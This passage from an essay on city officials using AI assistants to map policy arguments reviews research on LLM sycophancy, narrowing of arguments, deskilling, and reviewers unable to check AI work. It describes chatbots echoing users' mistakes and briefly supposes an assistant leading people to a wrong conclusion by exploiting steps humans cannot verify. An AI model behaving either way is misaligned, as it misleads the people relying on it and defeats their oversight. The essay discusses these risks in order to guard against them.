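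Finally, a colleague can ask the head of transport to defend the map with the assistant switched off. The colleague should pick a few important links and ask why each holds, then change a premise and ask what follows. For example, would she still use the comparison district to adjust the police figures if it had introduced its own 30 km/h limit that year? If she can't answer, she isn't ready to face the council, even if the map is right. But someone who knows the argument well can also defend a map that is wrong, so the colleague should have the file open while she talks.

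## When the division of labour breaks down

Even if the assistant rarely invents a box and the head of transport isn't swayed by its verdicts, they can still produce a bad recommendation. The assistant may repeat her own mistake back to her, or both may miss an argument that a resident would raise immediately. Over the years, her staff may lose the skill to notice such problems. And somebody still has to sign work that is too long or technical for anyone at the city to check.

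### The assistant returns the user's own mistake

Suppose the head of transport tells the assistant, "I think the limit clearly worked. Can you check the argument?" LLMs tend to agree with the views their users express, even wrong ones, which researchers call sycophancy. If the assistant replies with a map that plays down the bridge closure, she may treat the map as a second opinion even though it mostly restates her own.

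In *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026) use the term "sycophantic dependence" for this loop, in which a user's error shapes the AI's advice and the advice then reinforces the error. Sixty people with little experience of chatbots ranked items by usefulness in four survival scenarios. In each scenario, they ranked the items alone, discussed them with GPT-4o, and then submitted a final ranking. The researchers scored the top six items against an expert ranking on a scale from 0 to 1, giving more weight to the highest places.

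People who started with worse rankings got worse advice. For each 0.1 decrease in the first ranking's score, the advice scored about 0.05 lower on average (95% interval 0.01 to 0.08). The first rankings contained an average of 2.2 items that didn't belong in the top six, and each additional one was associated with about 0.26 more wrong items in the advice. When more of a person's errors reappeared in the advice, their final ranking tended to be less accurate.

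These correlations have another possible explanation. Some wrong items may look useful to both people and LLMs, so GPT-4o might have recommended them even without seeing anyone's ranking. Comparing its advice with rankings it made alone would help settle this, but the paper doesn't include that comparison.

*Invisible Saboteurs* (Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence of cause and effect. The researchers asked 24 students who were new to machine learning to fix two faulty models. Each student used one chatbot that went along with misconceptions and another that corrected them. With the agreeable chatbot, the students kept more of their misconceptions and did significantly worse. Yet 71% noticed no difference between the chatbots, and on average the students rated them equally helpful. Because the researchers made one chatbot agreeable on purpose, the study shows how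 much harm sycophancy can do, but not how often ordinary chatbots cause it.

A sycophantic assistant can still be better than none. *When AI performs, what remains?* (Riva, La Rocca and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on how AI use affects people's abilities, describes an experiment in which 1,500 people made economic decisions with a measurably sycophantic model. The model still improved accuracy on questions with objective answers and brought people with opposite initial opinions closer together. When the researchers made the model more sycophantic, opinions converged less.

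Better prompting helped only a little in Koyuturk and colleagues' study. After the first two scenarios, all participants watched a video warning about sycophancy. One group then learned five general tips for writing prompts, while the other learned five tips aimed at sycophancy, such as leaving their own assumptions out of the prompt and asking for criticism and evidence. Compared with the general tips, the sycophancy tips cut by about three quarters the odds that GPT-4o would repeat a wrong item at the same place in the ranking. But they had no detectable effect on how many errors carried over (p = 0.71) or on the accuracy of people's final rankings. The abstract's claim that the training "significantly improved AI advice" is too strong, because GPT-4o can copy fewer positions without giving better advice.

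It is safer to keep the opinion out of the conversation. The head of transport has already written down her first judgement, and the assistant should finish its own map before seeing it. An officer can test for the problem by giving the assistant the same file in two new conversations, once with the message "I think the limit worked" and once with "I don't think the limit worked". If the assistant flags different links, it is responding to the opinion. This test can't remove the influence of the memo, which states its conclusion in both conversations. The officer could try a third conversation with only the evidence pages.

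### The range of arguments narrows

An assistant that ignores the user's opinion may still offer everyone the same few arguments. In *Argument Collapse*, Kim, Chang and colleagues (2026) collected 1,039 short essays that people had written for 195 *New York Times* debates. They then had five LLMs, one each from the GPT, Claude, Gemini, DeepSeek and MiniMax families, write essays on the same questions. For each debate, they compared the human writers' main arguments with one another, and did the same with one typical argument from each LLM. They counted an argument as unique if no other in its group substantially overlapped with it.

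By this measure, 65.3% of the human arguments were unique, compared with 3.4% of the LLMs' arguments. In a debate about whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness, all five LLMs argued that people should keep up basic hygiene but stop pursuing total sterility. Only two of the nine human writers made that argument. Another wrote that ideas of hygiene differ between cultures, a point missing from all five LLMs' typical arguments.

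The difference is probably smaller in everyday use. Newspaper editors who invite several people to a debate usually want them to disagree, and choosing one typical argument from each LLM hides some of the variation in its answers. Kim and colleagues also acknowledge that a different argument isn't necessarily a better one. But they found a similar pattern among essays that shared a main argument, where 41.0% of the human writers' supporting arguments were unique, compared with 9.1% of the LLMs'. People more often cited a specific case or proposed a concrete measure, while the LLMs more often used general principles and hedged statements.

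When Kim and colleagues told each LLM to write a set of essays that differed as much as possible, the share of unique main arguments rose to between 45% (GPT) and 82% (Gemini). But a typical LLM still produced only about half of the distinct arguments that the human writers had made. All five LLMs together produced 73.9% of them, including 98.1% of those that several people had made but only 67.8% of those that just one person had made. Many of the LLMs' extra arguments matched nothing the human writers had written. Some of these may be useful additions, and others may be padding.

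Using an AI to choose the best arguments could narrow the range again. Kim and colleagues tested six automatic evaluators, including two that other researchers trained on human preferences. Each favoured essays with a common main argument over essays with a unique one in roughly 60% to 75% of debates. An assistant that lists twenty objections but shows the head of transport only its top three may well leave out the unusual one.

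In the memo's case, some drivers may now avoid the centre and cut through residential streets, in which case the limit has moved some crashes rather than prevented them. The file has no figures for those streets, and neither the officer nor the assistant has raised the possibility. The map still looks complete, because every explanation has a box and most of the objections have replies. A reader can spot an unanswered objection by its missing reply, but nothing in the diagram shows that an objection was never raised, and a tidier layout gives the reader less reason to look for one.

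Someone who lives on one of those streets might mention the extra traffic straight away. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) gives some reason to ask residents, because it reports that heavy LLM users cited statistics and expert opinion more often in their essays, while people who wrote without an LLM were more likely to draw on personal experience. The city should therefore collect objections from residents, bus drivers and its own staff. It should do this before it shows them a map, because a study cited in *PAUSE* (2026) found that people who saw a framework written by an LLM came up with a narrower set of ideas, even after they had stopped using it.

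A rule of thumb from the mathematicians Alan Turing and I. J. Good can show whether to keep looking. It estimates the chance that the next suggestion will be new by dividing the number of suggestions made only once by the total number, counting repeats. If four colleagues make 20 suggestions and 8 came up only once, the chance is about 40%, so the search is far from finished. But if five LLMs each list the same four objections, the total is also 20, none came up only once, and the estimate is zero. The rule assumes that suggestions are independent, so it should be used only for lists that people wrote separately.

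### Skill fades or never forms

Someone has to recognise when a box in the map is missing or misplaced, and that takes practice. Cullen and colleagues' students practised for about 120 hours. If an AI assistant drafts every map, staff save time but get less practice.

Riva and colleagues cite a distinction between deskilling, in which people lose an ability they had, and "never-skilling", in which beginners don't acquire it. Cline (2026), in *Who learns to think like a lawyer*, argues that junior lawyers learn by drafting memos for a senior lawyer to correct, and that the mental work is in writing a memo, not reading one. Similarly, a junior officer who has only ever approved the assistant's maps may not have learned to map an argument.

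Much of the concern about AI's effect on critical thinking comes from surveys. In one survey of 319 knowledge workers, those with more confidence in generative AI reported less critical thinking, while those with more confidence in themselves reported more. In another, of 666 people, frequent AI users scored lower on critical thinking, but Riva and colleagues classify those scores as self-reported too. Neither survey shows that AI caused the lower scores, because people who dislike effortful thinking may use AI more. Self-ratings are also unreliable, because people may not notice how AI affects their thinking, as Zhi and colleagues' experiment suggested.

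Experiments that take the AI away and measure what people can do without it are more informative. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three. In each, some people solved problems with access to GPT-5 and others worked alone. The researchers then removed the AI without warning and gave everyone three more problems.

In the first experiment, people who had used the AI solved 57% of the final fraction problems, against 74% for the others. That gap probably overstates the effect of using the AI. The researchers had excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the earlier problems, and AI users could pass this test by copying the AI's answers. In total, they excluded 43 people from the group without AI for poor performance or failed attention checks, but only 6 from the AI group. When a second experiment screened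 people before they used the AI, the gap narrowed, with AI users solving 71% against 77% for the others. A third experiment used reading comprehension, which is closer to argument mapping, and the figures were 76% and 89%.

The table adds studies that Riva and colleagues review, and one of law students.

| People and task | Result without AI |
|---|---|
| 585 adults, fractions (Liu and colleagues) | Solved 71%, against 77% for people who never had AI |
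| 168 adults, reading (Liu and colleagues) | Solved 76%, against 89% |
| Nearly 1,000 high-school students, mathematics | Exam performance 17% lower after unrestricted use of a GPT-4 tutor |
| 52 developers, learning a programming library | Quiz scores of about 50%, against 67% |
| Undergraduates, learning an unfamiliar topic | Test scores 0.27 standard deviations higher, and still higher a week later |
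| 133 patent lawyers, three months of drafting | Senior lawyers did better on a later task, but juniors showed no average gain |
| Customer-support agents | Kept part of their productivity gain during outages |
| Doctors, colonoscopies | Found precancerous growths in 22.4% of examinations, down from 28.4% before they began using AI routinely |
| About 100 law students, legal memos | Those who had used AI earlier wrote better memos |

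The colonoscopy study was observational and its AI was not generative, so it is only weak evidence about LLMs. In the other studies, the results seem to depend on how people use the AI. In Liu and colleagues' second experiment, people who mainly asked for answers later solved 65% of the problems, while those who asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as people without AI. Participants chose how to use the AI, so other differences between them may explain the gap. But the school experiment also tested a version of its tutor that gave hints instead of solutions, and this version largely avoided the fall in exam performance.

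The law-student result is the most encouraging for the head of transport, because the task was so similar to hers. Four Minnesota Law professors ran the randomised study, which the school's *Research Insights* describes. Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?*, by a consultant who commented on a draft of the study, describes the design in more detail. Students had 75 minutes to combine five legal sources into a summary of a rule, and one group used Gemini 2.5 Pro. Then, without AI, everyone answered questions from memory and applied the rule to a client's problem.

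The AI group did better on the client's problem. But students could consult their earlier summaries, and the AI group's were much better, so good notes could explain the result even if their skills had not improved. The test from memory is a better measure of what students had learned, and on that test the study found no loss from using AI. In a final stage, all the students revised their work with AI, and some of the strongest memos got worse.

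Only one of the studies here combined argument mapping with an LLM. Crudele and Raffaghelli (2026), in *Gotcha! Enhancing Argumentation as a Basis for Critical Thinking*, followed 17 students at the University of Padua. Ten used ChatGPT and made maps, five of ordinary texts and five of texts that included other media. The other seven used ChatGPT without maps. At the end, each student wrote an opinion, and the researchers scored it out of 6. The average was 3.38 for students who mapped ordinary texts, 4.40 for those who mapped mixed media and 3.93 for those who used ChatGPT alone. The differences between the groups were not significant.

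Both mapping groups got better at making maps, and the group with ordinary texts improved more, from 2.5 to 5.8 out of 7. The abstract also reports an improvement in critical thinking, but that score fell from 6.75 to 6.5 in one mapping group and stayed at 7.25 in the other. The researchers didn't assign students to groups at random, most of the students were new to the then newly released ChatGPT, and no group made maps without it. Crudele and Raffaghelli present this as an exploratory case study, and it is too small to outweigh the larger experiments or to show that mapping protects people from losing skill.

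On balance, there is good evidence that getting answers from an AI can reduce what people do without it immediately afterwards, but it is much less clear that the loss lasts. Liu and colleagues tested people within minutes and didn't pay them more for correct answers, so some may simply have stopped trying. *PAUSE* cites one longer study, of 3.2 million exchanges with a tutoring program over ten years. After ChatGPT came out, students spent far less time on the kinds of problem AI could solve for them, and they later did worse on supervised tests of what they remembered.

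The city could check for a loss of skill by having staff map a short memo without the assistant every few months. If the unassisted maps get worse while assisted work stays good, the assistant's help is masking a decline in skill. New staff should draft a map first and then ask the assistant for hints. *Beyond Access* (2026) tested guided use of an LLM in a statistics course. Students with guidance scored 23 points higher on one unassisted quiz than students without an LLM, but their 14-point lead in the final exam could be due to chance.

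Practising skills takes time, so the city should decide which ones its officers need to keep. It may not matter if they forget how to lay out the boxes in an argument map, as long as they can still notice when a box combines a police count with a claim about its cause.

### Nobody can check the work

Skilled staff may still be unable to check what an assistant produces. Suppose a future assistant builds a traffic model of the whole city, with 3,000 assumptions, and concludes that the council should extend the limit. Reading the assumptions at three minutes each would take 150 hours. Some would need a statistician to check them, and others might rest on patterns in the data that no person could find or follow.

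A reviewer who can't tell right conclusions from wrong ones will approve both equally often, so her approval doesn't make a conclusion more likely to be right. If the assistant is right 90% of the time and she approves 95% of whatever it sends her, an approved conclusion still has a 90% chance of being right. If she could stop half of the wrong conclusions while still approving 95% of the right ones, that chance would rise to about 94%. If she can't tell them apart, her review takes time, blocks a few good conclusions and makes the rest look safer than they are.

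It is also hard to tell whether to trust the assistant with such work. *Promises and pitfalls of artificial intelligence for legal applications* (2024) argues that legal tasks are easier to evaluate when the correct answer is clear and the relevant information is available. The tasks that would change the profession most are harder to evaluate, so people are more likely to overestimate how well AI does them. The same is probably true of the city's work. The city can easily test whether an assistant copies crash figures correctly, but not whether it accurately predicts the effect of a citywide limit.

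A person who can't follow the whole argument can still check parts of it. She can open a source and see whether the figure is there. If she checks a random sample of 60 of the 3,000 assumptions against their sources and finds no mistakes, she can be 95% confident that fewer than about 5% are wrong. Even without understanding the model, she and the council can decide whether the predicted fall in crashes would be worth the delay.

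Each check has a limit. A figure can match its source and be irrelevant to the conclusion. An error rate of 5% would still mean 150 wrong assumptions. If only one assumption is wrong but the conclusion depends on it, a sample of 60 has a 2% chance of including it. Good judgement about the trade-off doesn't help if the model's estimates are wrong. An assistant trying to lead people to a wrong conclusion could exploit the fact that the conclusion depends on things people can't check.

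So the reply refutes the claim that people can add nothing, but partial checks don't justify approving the whole conclusion. A more specific signature would tell the council what was and wasn't checked. The head of transport could write, "I checked 60 assumptions against their sources and found no errors. I could not check how the model combines them." If reviewers approve work with planted faults as often as sound work, their signatures are no evidence that the work is sound.

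Sometimes the city can test the conclusion without understanding the reasoning. It could choose 20 of 40 residential streets at random, introduce the limit there, and compare speeds on both sets after a few weeks. Crashes on so few streets would be too rare to tell the city much, but speeds would show whether drivers slowed down. This works because the council can take the signs down. Where a mistake would be serious and irreversible, the city shouldn't act on a conclusion that it can neither check nor test.

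### Responsibility exists only on paper

If the city acts on an unchecked conclusion and people get hurt, an investigator will find the name of whoever approved it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that in an automated system, the nearest person can absorb the blame and so protect the technology and the organisations behind it, even if that person had little control over what happened.

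One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand at high altitude. They made serious mistakes, but blaming only them overlooks the role of the automation, which had left them with little practice at flying this way and then returned control to them at a difficult moment.

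Lawyers already answer for AI-produced work they file. Midwest Frontier AI mentions that a court ordered an Iowa lawyer to pay a sanction in 2025 after the lawyer used AI instead of a paid legal database. It also mentions a North Carolina federal prosecutor who resigned in 2026, after a 30-year career, having reportedly used AI to catch up on a filing. Both accounts are one line long, and the second is explicitly hearsay, so they don't show how much either lawyer had checked or whether an employer was partly to blame.

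Whether someone punished for an AI's mistake is a moral crumple zone depends on whether they could have found the mistake and refused to sign. A lawyer who chooses to use a chatbot and has time to look up the cases it cites, but doesn't, is responsible in the ordinary sense. It would be different if an employer chose the tool, set a deadline that left no time for checking and required a signature anyway. The Iowa lawyer apparently lacked good access to sources, but could presumably still have declined to file.

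A city can look for the problem before anything goes wrong. If an officer approves 40 maps a day, each with 40 boxes, she has about 18 seconds per box in an eight-hour day with no breaks. Her manager can work this out from the log, so the manager should share responsibility for the result. Another warning sign is an approval form with no way to record "not checked". Adding that option would let staff be honest, provided that using it delays the decision and doesn't count against them.

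The law professors who ran the Minnesota study advise lawyers not to use AI for legal tasks when they are tired or under artificially tight deadlines. That is sensible, but the person who signs often doesn't set the deadline. The city should therefore record who chose the assistant, who decided how much time to allow for checking, and who accepted the parts that nobody could check. Even with this record, senior staff may not accept blame, and a junior officer may still be afraid to refuse to sign. But if the council asks why a wrong figure got through, the head of transport will have to explain how much time she gave the officer for checking, as well as what the officer missed.
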